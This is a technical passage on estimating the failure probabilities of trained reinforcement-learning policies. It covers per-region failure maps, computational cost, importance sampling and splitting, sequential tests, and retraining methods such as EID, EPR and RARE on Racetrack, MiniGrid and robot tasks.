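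Retesting the cell on fresh runs removes this bias. Another 200 runs from the same cell will produce 10 failures on average, because luck in the old runs doesn't affect the new ones. The new estimate should use only the new runs, since pooling them with the old ones would bring back part of the bias. If only one cell is retested, its new interval needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and if ten are, the correction is for ten cells instead of 1,000. Retesting still misses any weak cell that happened to look good the first time, because that cell isn't selected for a retest.

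### When there is no natural grid

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* suggests dividing every variable into ten intervals as an alternative to partitioning by location. This works for two or three variables, but with 20, as a robot with many joints might have, it would produce $10^{20}$ regions. The evaluator then has to build regions from the few variables that seem most important and draw the rest at random. The MiniGrid experiments used this approach, with the agent's cell defining the region. If the policy failed only when two obstacles blocked the same narrow passage, the failures would be spread thinly over many cells, and no cell might look weak. Grouping the same runs by the number of obstacles in the passage would make the pattern obvious, but the evaluator would have to think of that grouping first.

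Camera images are even harder to partition, because similar images can come from situations with very different risks. If a simulator generates the images, the evaluator can instead partition the variables used to generate them, such as the car's location, the weather and the time of day. An evaluator with only recorded images has neither these variables nor a way to restart the policy from the recorded situations.

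Some states that an evaluator can set up would never occur in use. For example, a simulator may allow a start at full speed in a corner that no real drive enters faster than walking pace. A failure there is real but may not matter. To check, the evaluator can run the policy from its ordinary start distribution and count how often it passes through the region. If it never does in 20,000 runs, the chance of a visit in any one run is below about 0.015% with 95% confidence. The region can therefore add at most that much to the overall failure probability, even if every visit ends in a crash.

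This limit applies only to that policy under those conditions. The Ring policy that never learned to drive on the top part of the map would have passed the check there. More training, a stronger gust of wind or a human driver handing over control can bring a policy into states it used to avoid. It makes sense to give such states a low priority but keep them on the map.

Many tasks have only one start state, such as the opening position in chess, so the partition has a single region and the heat map has a single colour. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* acknowledges that its method does not apply directly to such problems. Test runs can instead begin from states in the middle of earlier episodes, but this requires an archive of visited states and a simulator that can restore them.

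### Mapping noise levels instead of start states

Even with a single start state, an evaluator can also divide up the conditions in which the policy operates. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) did this for policies that a buyer can query but not inspect. They trained one policy with each of four algorithms for each of three simulated robots (an ant, a car and a simple point robot), and ran 10,000 episodes at each noise setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete the task or if its safety cost exceeded 100.

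A setting passed if the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its failure probability was at most 5%. GS and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction across the settings in each grid, usually nine, so that all the limits in a grid hold simultaneously with 90% confidence. The correction raised the limits only slightly. For example, 460 failures in 10,000 episodes gave an upper limit of 5.10% in a grid of nine settings and 5.14% in a grid of 15.

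Ten of the 12 policies failed even without noise. The two that passed were both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises safety violations during training. They failed in 0.8% of episodes with the ant and 2.9% with the point robot. It was important to count task failures as well as safety violations, because an evaluator who looked only at safety would have concluded that noise made one of the ant policies safe. Without noise, that policy, trained with another algorithm called PPO, exceeded the safety budget in 98% of episodes and failed its task in 16%. With a little sensor noise, it never exceeded the budget but failed the task in 86%.

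The results for the TRPO-Lagrangian car form a small map of their own. The noise levels are fractions of each variable's range:

| Noise in actions | No sensor noise | Sensor noise 0.05 | Sensor noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60% failures, upper limit 5.10% (fail) | 74.1% (fail) | 83.4% (fail) |
| 0.05 | 4.44% failures, upper limit 4.93% (pass) | 74.3% (fail) | 84.2% (fail) |
| 0.10 | 4.35% failures, upper limit 4.84% (pass) | 74.8% (fail) | 84.2% (fail) |

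Sensor noise severely degrades this policy, while noise in its actions makes hardly any difference. In the first column, the car fails the test under perfect conditions but passes when its actions become less reliable. The three settings had 460, 444 and 435 failures. Counts of this size vary by about 21 from chance alone, so all three are compatible with the same failure probability. GS and colleagues counted 459 and 481 failures when they retested the undisturbed car in other experiments. A "fail" this close to the threshold means only that 10,000 episodes were not enough to show a failure probability below 5%.

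The undisturbed car had a mean return of 23.35, but the reported lower limit was −276.64. A gap that wide implies that the calculation allowed returns to span a range of 20,000, which makes the limit useless. The car trained with PPO failed in 20% of episodes under a deliberate attack of size 0.06 on its sensors, but in 65% under uniform random noise of size 0.05. Since an attacker could always choose to add random noise, the two scales are probably not comparable.

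Changes to the course layout come closest to a test of different start states. Changes labelled mild raised the TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9%, and those labelled hard raised it to 15.8%. The PPO car's failure rate rose from 19.5% to 90.9% with the mild changes and to 68.3% with the hard ones. Both policies failed more often with the mild changes, so testing only the hard layouts would have missed the worst results.

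Every percentage in these experiments is an average over randomly drawn start states, so none of them would reveal bad start states like policy B's. Finding those would require a map over both start regions and noise levels. With 1,000 cells and nine noise settings, the map would have 9,000 combinations. The Bonferroni-corrected Hoeffding formula requires about 64,000 runs for each, or 576 million in total.

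## What a map of failures costs

The number of steps needed to map failures over many start states is the number of cells times the runs per cell times the average steps per run. A map of 1,000 cells at 18,445 runs each takes 18.4 million runs. If the average run lasts 50 steps, that makes 922 million steps, each requiring a call to the policy network to choose an action. Gros and colleagues measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per call in 2022, so the calls alone would take between 256 and 1,025 hours if made one after another. The runs are independent, so 100 processors could finish in 3 to 10 hours.

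A few very long runs can account for most of the simulation steps. If 5% of the drives circle until they reach the limit of 10,000 steps and the rest last 50, the average is about 548 steps, so the map takes about eleven times as many steps as it would if every drive lasted 50.

### How cost grows with the size of the map

In the 2022 study, Gros and colleagues measured how the required computation grows by redrawing the Barto-big map on finer and finer grids. At refinement $N$, each cell becomes a square of $N^2$ smaller cells, so the original 990 cells become 24,750 at $N = 5$. The model grew from a few million states to almost 150 million. For each grid size, they trained five policies, chosen to have similar training returns, and checked each policy from every cell with the car at rest. The whole study took 158,377 hours of processing time, or about 18 years. Klauck, who co-wrote the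 study, reports in the dissertation *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (2022) that it used a lower slip probability than usual, 10%, to make the largest maps easier to drive.

The number of runs per cell barely grew with map size. It stayed between roughly 1,000 and 5,000 for the well-trained policies, and differed more between policies than between map sizes. This is expected, because the number of runs needed depends on the failure probability, not the number of states in the model. The time per cell grew about linearly with $N$, because drives across a finer grid take more steps.

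The total time grew much faster, since there were also more cells. If the time per cell is proportional to $N$, the whole map takes $N^2 \times N = N^3$ times as long, or 125 times as long at $N = 5$. So a single estimate remains practical in a huge model, but a complete map may not. The study refined only the grid, and testing moving starts as well would multiply the time again.

### Half-trained policies take longest to check

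Gros and colleagues also checked networks saved every 5,000 episodes during training, up to 25,000 on the original map and 45,000 on the map with $N = 2$. The time per cell rose and then fell as training progressed, a pattern they call easy-hard-easy. Barely trained networks crashed almost every time, well-trained ones usually reached the goal, and those in between sometimes crashed and sometimes reached the goal.

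The variance of a single run's result, $p(1-p)$, explains most of this. To get a normal interval with an error of $\varepsilon$ at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 9,604 runs at a failure probability of 0.5, but only 1,825 at 0.05 or 0.95. Run length adds to the effect, since a policy that crashes at once also has very short runs.

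The same pattern appears within a single map. At $N = 3$, the researchers compared a good policy with a bad one, cell by cell. Near the start line, the bad policy nearly always failed, and checking it was quicker. In the first bend it sometimes succeeded, and checking it could take ten times as long as checking the good one, or longer. A simple hand-written controller, which braked near walls and otherwise accelerated towards the goal, also needed more runs than the trained networks because it drove more riskily.

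Average return only loosely predicted how much work a policy took to check. Policies with a middling return did not consistently take more work than good ones. This may be because a policy can earn a middling return by always failing from half the cells and always succeeding from the others, and all of those cells are easy to check.

The pattern in the number of runs appears only if the software adapts that number to the results. According to Budde and colleagues, the tool modes previously defaulted to an adaptive method by Chen when the user set an error. The newer default fixes the number in advance for the worst case, $p = 0.5$, so it makes 9,701 runs in every cell, easy or hard. This wastes runs in the easy cells, but Chen's method has no complete proof of soundness.

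Budde and colleagues mention a sound two-step compromise. The evaluator uses part of the permitted 5% chance of being wrong to compute a rough interval for the failure probability, then plans the remaining runs for the value in that interval that requires the most runs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trial runs fail. A 99% interval then puts the failure probability at no more than about 7%, and roughly 3,000 fresh runs are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with the remaining 4% chance of being wrong. The total is about 4,000 runs instead of 9,701.

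### Rare failures

To measure rare failures, an evaluator has to set a relative error $r$, which means putting $\varepsilon = rp$ into the formula above:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{r^2\, p}.$$

At $p = 0.001$ and a relative error of 10%, this gives about 384,000 runs for a single cell. The evaluator needs to see about 384 failures however rare they are, so a failure probability of one in a million takes about 384 million runs. Showing only that the probability is below some limit takes far fewer, such as the 2,995 runs without a failure for a limit of 0.1%. But an evaluator who wants to know how often a rare failure happens, or to compare two good policies, has to make failures more frequent in the simulation and then correct the estimate for that change.

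### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator. Suppose a car crashes only if its first four accelerations all fail, which has probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$ on the usual road. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a different distribution for the random events, called the proposal. Here it raises the slip probability to 0.6 for the first four moves.
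2. Run the policy under the proposal. The car now crashes in $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of runs.
3. Give each run a weight, the product over its steps of the true probability of what happened divided by its probability under the proposal. A crash has the weight $(0.2/0.6)^4 = 1/81$.
4. Add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the number of all runs. On average this gives $0.1296/81 = 0.0016$, the true value.

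In this example, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 2,600 runs instead of 240,000. The evaluator has to be able to change the simulator's random events and get their probabilities, but doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

The saving depends on the proposal. Suppose the four dangerous moves come after 40 harmless ones, and the evaluator raises the slip probability for the whole drive. The harmless moves then also affect the weights, and multiply the average squared weight of a crash by $(5/3)^{40}$, about 750 million. Nearly every run has a weight close to zero and a tiny number have enormous ones, so an estimate from a few thousand runs will almost always be far too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem with rare outputs of language models, where the estimate can collapse if the proposal seldom produces the most likely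 failures, even though the simulation contains more failures than before.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, therefore let the proposal depend on the current state, so that it disturbs the system only where a disturbance matters. In one of their four tests, a simple controller keeps a pendulum upright against random pushes. The pendulum falls about twice in 100,000 runs, to the left or to the right. They compared their method with the cross-entropy method, which gradually fits a proposal to the failures it finds. The version they tested ignored the state. With 50,000 runs per trial, it underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average, because its proposal pushed in only one direction and missed half the falls.

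The ten trials of that method also agreed closely, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the relative error, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed that its estimates were less than half the true value. The state-dependent proposal's estimates were off by 4% on average.

A common safeguard is to keep drawing some runs from the true distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, applied this to start states. They drew a share $\alpha$ of the start states from a suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary start distribution $\mu$. If $q$ is the distribution over the suspected region, the weight of a start state $s$ is

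$$w(s) = \frac{\mu(s)}{\alpha\, q(s) + (1-\alpha)\,\mu(s)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

so no single run can dominate the estimate, and a sound upper limit on the failure probability is possible. For a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller, a million runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. The suspected region had missed some of the failures. The new limit is closer to the truth, but few decisions would turn on the difference.

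### Importance sampling on trained policies

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot. The random events were bumps and dips in the ground, which the simulator chose from 10,000 candidates as the robot walked. A small network trained on earlier runs scored each candidate's risk, and the proposal distribution favoured the risky ones.

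From 119,990 simulated runs, He and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 0.000358. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs. Their comparison with a later version of the policy shows that the original failed at least 681 times when terrain was drawn from their proposal distribution. This distribution chose terrain uniformly 1% of the time, which limits the importance weight of one step to 100. The product of the weights over 30 steps could still be extremely large, so they also monitored the accumulated weight and returned to uniform sampling when necessary.

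They also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, where every trial costs time. Uneven weights reduce the information in a sample, and a common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For He and colleagues' 50 trials, it was 12.4. The estimated failure probability of the original policy was 11%, with an interval from 6% to 17%. They calculated that interval by resampling the trials they had, so it cannot account for a kind of failure that never occurred in those trials.

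Each of these results is one number for a whole distribution of situations. Mapping 1,000 start cells at 120,000 runs each would take 120 million runs, and a proposal that works well from one cell may work badly from another.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone and makes copies of runs that are getting close to failure. It needs an importance function, a number for each state that should rise as failure comes nearer, and a series of levels for that number. In the four-slip example, the importance function could be the number of slips so far. The steps are:

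1. Start 1,000 runs and stop each one when it reaches the first level or can no longer do so. About 200 will slip on the first move.
2. Save the complete simulator state of the runs that reached the level.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and see what share reaches the next level.
4. Repeat up to the last level, which is the failure itself, and multiply the shares. Here that gives about $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.0016$.

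The 4,000 partial runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 13% of the true value, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would give one of about 40%.

Splitting does not require the evaluator to know any probabilities, but the simulator has to save and restore its state mid-run, including the policy's memory if it has one. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, stores such a checkpoint at every level. Splitting is useless if nothing random happens after the start of a run, because all copies of the run would be identical.

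A poor importance function wastes copies on runs that are unlikely to fail. In Racetrack, comparing the car's distance to the nearest wall with its braking distance would work better than using the distance to the wall alone. A car creeping along a wall is safe, while a fast car in the middle of the road may already be unable to stop. Splitting on distance alone would mostly copy the slow cars, so most estimates would be too low and an occasional one much too high. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in reliability models, where a failure may depend on the exact order in which timers run out. Its solution, a prototype in the same toolset as modes, works backwards from the failure to find which timer values can still lead to it.

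Choosing the levels is easier to automate. Some versions of splitting set each level during the simulation, so that a fixed share of the runs reaches it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) keeps the levels fixed and divides a given computing budget among them as results come in. These three splitting studies deal with networks and reliability models, so they are weaker evidence that splitting works for trained policies than the robot experiments are that importance sampling does.

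### Spending fewer runs on easy cells

Most maps need no rare-event method, because the evaluator is looking for cells where the policy fails often. Measuring every cell to the same precision wastes runs. The evaluator can instead start with large blocks and divide only the suspicious ones. Estimating 10,000 cells at 9,701 runs each takes 97 million runs. Estimating 100 blocks of 100 cells first, then the individual cells in ten of those blocks, takes about 10.7 million.

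But a large block can hide a small weak region, and testing the block as a whole doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule one out. To rule out a single cell with a failure probability of 50% or more in a block of 100 cells, the evaluator has to show that the block's average failure probability is below 0.5%, which takes 598 runs without a failure. Testing each cell separately takes five runs without a failure per cell, or 500 in total.

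Another remedy is to do the next runs where the result is most uncertain. Dietrich and colleagues found their suspected failure region this way, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested points from nearby ones. They usually chose the next start state where the prediction was uncertain and close to the boundary between success and failure, and occasionally chose one at random. This saves many runs if neighbouring start states behave alike, but a trained network can fail in one isolated spot that a smooth prediction may miss. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) also uses a predictive model to choose the test points, then estimates the failure probability with importance sampling.

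If the evaluator only wants to know whether a cell is weak, the sequential probability ratio test can stop as soon as the answer is clear. For a threshold of 10%, the evaluator might choose to compare failure probabilities of 11% and 9%. After $n$ runs with $k$ failures, the ratio of their likelihoods is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.11}{0.09}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.89}{0.91}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With a permitted error of 5% in each direction, the evaluator calls the cell weak once $\Lambda$ reaches 19, calls it not weak once $\Lambda$ falls to 1/19, and otherwise makes another run. Fifteen failures in a row are enough to call the cell weak, and 133 successes in a row are enough to call it not weak. The evaluator can check this test after every run, unlike the intervals that become unsound when checked repeatedly.

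| True failure probability | Average runs until the test stops | Runs for an estimate within 0.01 (normal interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 150 | 381 |
| 5% | about 270 | 1,825 |
| 10% | about 2,000 | 3,458 |
| 20% | about 135 | 6,147 |
| 50% | about 35 | 9,604 |

The cells that need the most simulation runs are now those with failure probabilities near the threshold, rather than near 50%. Between 9% and 11%, the test may give either answer, and Budde and colleagues count it as sound only if both answers are accepted in that range. Narrowing the range greatly increases the number of runs needed for borderline cells. Correcting for testing 1,000 cells at once requires about 3.4 times as many runs for cells far from the threshold.

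Suppose 900 of 1,000 cells fail 1% of the time, 80 fail 20% of the time and 20 lie at the threshold. Without that correction, the test needs about 186,000 runs for the whole map, roughly 1% of the 18.4 million at the start. The test only sorts the cells into weak and not weak, so the evaluator still needs fresh runs from the weak cells to measure how weak they are.

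## Retraining a policy where it is weak

A developer who knows a policy's weak regions can train it further there. But training changes the policy everywhere, so a map of its failures soon goes out of date. On Barto-big, 20,000 more episodes were enough to create a new weak area. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* therefore makes evaluation part of the training run:

1. Train normally for 10,000 episodes. Before that, the policy fails almost everywhere and a map would be of little use.
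2. Pause training and use DSMC to give every region a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
3. Train for another 10,000 episodes, with more of the training devoted to low-scoring regions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Racetrack training had ten of these evaluation stages and 110,000 episodes in total, while MiniGrid had three stages and 40,000 episodes.

The score can be the probability of reaching the goal, or the average return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score based on return is also lower for cells far from the goal. For example, if a return of −50 is rescaled to 0 and a return of 100 to 1, a cell from which the car always reaches the goal on step 50 scores only 0.74. That cell would get extra training even though its failure probability is zero.

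The evaluation stages can require far more episodes than training. During training, the researchers accepted an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, for which the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell. On a map with 600 free cells, ten stages would then take about 4.4 million runs, 40 times the number of training episodes. Adaptive methods need fewer runs, and an evaluation run takes less computation than a training episode because it does not update the network. But the published comparisons give every algorithm the same number of training episodes and do not count the evaluation runs, so they do not show whether ordinary training would have done as well with the same total computation.

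### Starting more episodes in weak regions

Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) changes where training episodes begin. Let $E(J_i)$ be the score of region $J_i$ and $\beta(J_i)$ its original share of the start distribution. After each evaluation stage, the program draws start regions with probability

$$p(J_i) = \frac{(1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J_i)}{\sum_j (1 - E(J_j) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J_j)},$$

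and then picks a start state uniformly from the chosen region. The small constant $\epsilon_p$, set to 0.2 in the experiments, keeps some training in regions where the policy already does well. An earlier version of EID had no such constant. The researchers found that adding it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting what it had learned.

For three equally likely regions, the formula gives these shares:

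| Region | Score | 1 − score + 0.2 | Share of new episodes | Share without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 19% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 65% | 84% |

The constant also limits how strongly EID can focus on one region. The weights run from 0.2 to 1.2, so a region where the policy always fails gets at most six times as many episodes as an equally likely region where it always succeeds. If the policy always fails in one of 100 equally likely regions and always succeeds in the other 99, the failing region's share of episodes rises from 1% to only 5.7%.

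EID also makes the training curve harder to interpret. If the scores in the table are goal probabilities, the policy fails in 32% of episodes under the original start distribution and 54% under the new one. The failure rate in training would jump after the evaluation stage even though the policy had not changed.

### Replaying more experience from weak regions

Evaluation-based prioritized replay (EPR) leaves the start distribution alone and changes how often deep Q-learning draws each stored move to update the network. It labels each move with the region $J_i$ in which its episode began and gives it the priority

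$$\delta = (1 - E(J_i) + \epsilon_p)^{\alpha}.$$

The chance of drawing a move is proportional to $\delta$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes all moves equally likely, and $\alpha = 1$ applies the full priority. The label refers to the start of the episode because DSMC scores only start states, so a state reached mid-drive may have no score of its own.

EPR reuses experience the program already has, whereas EID collects new experience. This difference matters when episodes vary in length. Suppose the three regions have contributed equally many episodes, but those from region 3 crash after 10 steps and the others last 40. Region 3 then supplies only 11% of the stored moves. With $\alpha = 1$, EPR raises region 3's share of the updates to 31%, while EID would start 65% of episodes there.

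Ordinary prioritized replay favours moves for which the network's value estimate was badly off. *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart* (Müller, 2022) shows how this can fail on the Maze map, which has long, narrow paths and many dead ends. With ordinary prioritized replay, training concentrated on the upper left of the map, and the policy's return averaged 0 over all start cells. A policy trained with EPR averaged 47. In a similar comparison, a policy trained with EID reached the goal with an average probability of 72%, against 62% for one trained with plain deep Q-learning. Each comparison shows only one pair of policies, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

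### What retraining can and cannot change

The choice of start states matters in practice because training time is limited and all states share one set of network weights. Extra episodes from a weak region give the network more examples of situations it handles badly and make errors there count for more in the updates. In theory, the choice should not matter, because an MDP with discounted rewards has a policy that achieves the highest possible return from every state and is therefore best for any start distribution.

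However, neither method changes the reward. Scoring regions by goal probability directs more training to places where the car crashes, but the network still learns to maximise discounted return, which can be higher for a risky shortcut than for a safe detour. Evaluation stages can therefore correct failures caused by too little training, but a developer has to change the reward to correct failures that the reward encourages.

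### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* adds the two methods to three base algorithms: deep Q-learning, dueling deep Q-learning, and advantage actor-critic. Dueling deep Q-learning uses a network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Advantage actor-critic trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them. It doesn't store past moves, so only EID works with it.

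On Racetrack, every episode began with the car at rest on a random free cell. The road was unusually slippery on the Barto-big and River maps, where half of all accelerations failed, compared with 10% on Maze. The agent lost 50 points for crashing, earned 100 for reaching the goal, and lost 5 for each step it stood still.

With deep Q-learning and return as the score, both methods mostly made returns more even across the map. The variance between cells fell by up to about 40%, most clearly on Maze. The average return also rose slightly, which suggests that the variance didn't fall just because good cells got worse. On River, both methods concentrated their training visits on the critical parts of the map, while plain deep Q-learning spread its visits fairly evenly.

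An overall average is a poor measure of this kind of retraining, as the dueling network on Maze shows. Its average return over the whole map was roughly the same with and without evaluation stages. But in the dead ends, where the car has to drive away from the goal before it can approach it, the return was clearly higher with evaluation stages.

Using goal probability as the score gave a similar picture:

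| Base algorithm | Task | Goal probability over the whole map | Goal probability in selected hard regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | Racetrack | Higher on Maze and River, no gain on Barto-big | Mostly larger gains |
| Dueling deep Q-learning | Racetrack (Maze) | About the same | Clearly higher |
| Actor-critic with EID | Racetrack | Higher on Barto-big, about the same on River | Not reported |
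| Deep Q-learning | MiniGrid | Higher | Larger gains |
| Dueling deep Q-learning | MiniGrid | Slightly lower with EID, higher with EPR | Higher, especially with EPR |

The actor-critic policies still performed poorly. On Maze, the standard version drove well near the goal line but could not find the goal from most of the map. Extra practice in weak regions with EID enlarged the area it could handle, but the policy still failed from most cells and remained far behind those of the other two algorithms.

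The gains are also less certain than the comparison suggests, because the researchers trained each policy several times and reported only the best result. If results across training runs follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This inflates the figures for every method, and most of all for the one whose results vary most. The large improvements in the dead ends are probably too big to be explained this way, but the slight gains in average return may not be. A developer who can train only once would also want to know the typical result.

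### Tasks with few start states

EID and EPR can only redirect training among the start states a task already has. Müller showed this limitation by applying EID to River-deadend, a Racetrack map on which every episode began on the start line. The trained policy reached a goal line from there only 80% of the time. According to a heat map, it drove adequately only in the leftmost part of the map, where it had done most of its training. The weak areas were too far from the start line for EID to direct much training to them by choosing among start cells.

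Müller's solution was to save states that the car visited during training and use some of them as additional start states. The thesis describes four ways to choose them: at random, or by picking states a few steps before a crash, states where the estimated value suddenly drops, or states unfamiliar to the network. In early experiments, the policy lost the ability to drive from the original start states if too many episodes began in the saved ones.

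Gros and colleagues developed this idea into a method called RARE, which they published in a shorter version in 2024 and in full in 2025. The name stands for "regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning". RARE works as follows:

1. Choose a start state, either an original one or one from an archive of visited states, and put the simulator in that state. If the simulator cannot restore states, a separate policy has to drive there first.
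2. Train from that state, and add states from the episode to the archive if the network's value estimates there are inconsistent or the state is unfamiliar.
3. At each evaluation stage, cut the archive to a fixed size, for example by keeping states that are far apart. On Maze, it kept 151.
4. Use DSMC to score the archived and original start states, and estimate the regret of each.
5. Use the estimated regrets to choose start states for the next 10,000 episodes, or to set replay priorities.

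Exact regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the current one, is usually unknown. RARE instead uses

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\mathrm{best}}(s) - E_{\pi}(s),$$

where $E_{\pi}(s)$ is the current score and $E_{\mathrm{best}}(s)$ is the best score from earlier stages for any state close to $s$. If DSMC has never scored a state nearby, $E_{\mathrm{best}}(s)$ is 1.

This estimate can fall to zero while the policy is still weak. Suppose the policy scores 0.30 in an area where 0.95 is possible. At the first evaluation, the estimated regret is 0.70, so the area gets extra training. If that training has no effect, the next evaluation compares 0.30 with an earlier best of 0.30, and the estimated regret drops to zero. RARE then treats the area as if the policy could do no better there, unless a nearby state once had a higher score.

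The version of RARE that changes the start distribution chooses a state with probability

$$
p(s) \propto
\begin{cases}
(1-\psi)\,\big(\hat R(s)+\epsilon_p\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is an original start state},\\
\psi\,\big(\hat R(s)+\epsilon_p\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is from the archive}.
\end{cases}
$$

The published formula divides these terms by a sum that contains $1-\hat R$ instead of $\hat R$, so its values generally would not add up to 1. The factor $\psi$ is the average score of the original start states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. If the policy starts to fail from these states, $\psi$ falls and the states gain weight. This is meant to prevent forgetting.

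A single sum over both groups makes this protection weak. With two original start states and 151 archived ones, all with the same estimated regret, the original states get only about 5% of the episodes even at $\psi = 0.2$. Normalising each group separately would give them 80%, which may be closer to what the researchers intended.

### How well RARE worked

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with deep Q-learning and with Go-Explore, which also restarts from visited states but favors those visited least often. In their introductory example, a Racetrack map with two start cells in one corner, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.50 for deep Q-learning, 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE. Restarting from visited states accounts for some of RARE's improvement over deep Q-learning, since Go-Explore also improved on it without using failure estimates.

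The full experiments covered three Racetrack maps and a MiniGrid task with a door and moving obstacles. On River-deadend, RARE and most other methods had roughly equal returns. On Maze and on Hansen-bigger, which has the longest drive, both versions of RARE had higher returns and goal probabilities than all the alternatives. In MiniGrid, deep Q-learning never found the goal, with or without prioritized replay. Go-Explore found it, but RARE did so more reliably.

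These averages include only the training runs in which the policy reached the goal at all. If seven of ten runs produce policies with a goal probability of 0.8 and the other three never reach the goal, the reported average is 0.8, but the average over all ten runs is 0.56. The published figures can therefore overstate the goal probability a developer should expect from a new run.

Gros and colleagues designed a map to test whether estimating regret helps. Its narrow passages make some cells hard for any policy. When they ranked states by score alone, too much of the training went to those cells. Ranking by estimated regret reduced this and gave a clearly higher return and goal probability. The map was built to bring out this effect, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not show how much estimating regret helps on ordinary maps.

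### Robots with continuous movement

Racetrack and MiniGrid have finitely many states and few actions. In *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tested RARE on simulated robots whose positions and controls vary continuously. He combined it with two widely used training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), and had to modify the simulator so it could restore states.

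In one task, a robot had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing boundaries at its sides. Scherer ended the episode at any safety violation and trained each policy with five random seeds. The results were mixed:

- For a car-like robot at medium difficulty, PPO with RARE survived slightly less often on average than PPO alone. But the standard deviation of the survival probability across seeds fell from 0.22 to 0.06.
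- For the same robot, SAC with RARE survived more often on average than SAC alone at both medium and high difficulty.
- For a simpler robot at high difficulty, SAC alone survived practically every episode, while both versions of RARE did considerably worse.

Five seeds are too few to estimate the spread reliably. If four policies survive 95% of episodes and the fifth survives 46%, the standard deviation is 0.22, so one unlucky run could account for the difference in the first result. Scherer also allowed an error of 0.1 in the survival probabilities and used training reward to choose which version of each policy to test, a method that can miss the best version. When he added a crash penalty to the reward, the standard algorithms improved and RARE's advantage generally shrank.

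A second task, driving to a series of randomly placed goals, had only one seed per setting. In the hardest version for the car, with rewards only for reaching goals and a penalty for crashing, PPO with RARE had a return of 5.58 and survived 36% of episodes, compared with 1.30 and 85% for PPO alone. Scherer suspects that PPO alone was safer mainly because its policy did very little.

RARE may also have been at a disadvantage here. The archive grouped states by the robot's position, but obstacles moved between episodes, so the same position could be safe in one episode and dangerous in the next. The evaluation stages also scored states by return, although Scherer was interested in safety. He concludes that RARE can make policies for continuous tasks safer, but not reliably. That is a reasonable conclusion from the circle results, but the single-seed results are too uncertain to add much.

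### Testing a retrained policy on fresh states

A model's score on its training data is usually a poor guide to its performance on new data. Evaluation stages raise a similar concern because the developer may test the finished policy on the same states that guided its training. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the final Racetrack maps show scores for the same cells that guided training.

The objection has limited force for those maps, because the cells with the car at rest are all the start states the task has, leaving no others to hold back. The final runs also use new random slips of the road. If the policy is fixed before these runs begin, the confidence interval for each cell is as valid as for any other policy.

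The problem is more serious when every evaluation stage uses the same representative state to score a large region. Once the policy handles that state well, the region's score might rise from 0.20 to 0.95 and its weight under EID would fall from 1.00 to 0.25, even if the policy still fails from many other states in the region. A final test from the same representative would also miss those failures, so the developer should draw a new start state for every run.

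Choosing the policy version with the lowest measured failure rate makes that version look more reliable than it is, the same selection bias that exaggerates the failure rate of the worst cell on a map. The remedy, as with the map, is to estimate the rate again from new runs made after the choice.

If there are many start states, a developer can reserve some in each region, say a tenth, and not start any training episodes or evaluation runs from them until training ends. The developer then freezes the policy and runs it from both groups. If it fails in 2% of runs from the states used in training and 9% from the reserved ones, the retraining has fixed particular states without fixing the region. The developer should estimate the overall failure probability from the reserved states, weighted by the original start distribution instead of the one EID used.

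The reserved states serve this purpose only once. If the developer retrains the policy because of the results on them, those states become part of the training process, and the next final test needs a new set. The same applies to retraining on counterexamples from a verifier. A simulator that generates random layouts can produce new start states with almost no effort, but with a physical robot someone has to set up each one by hand.

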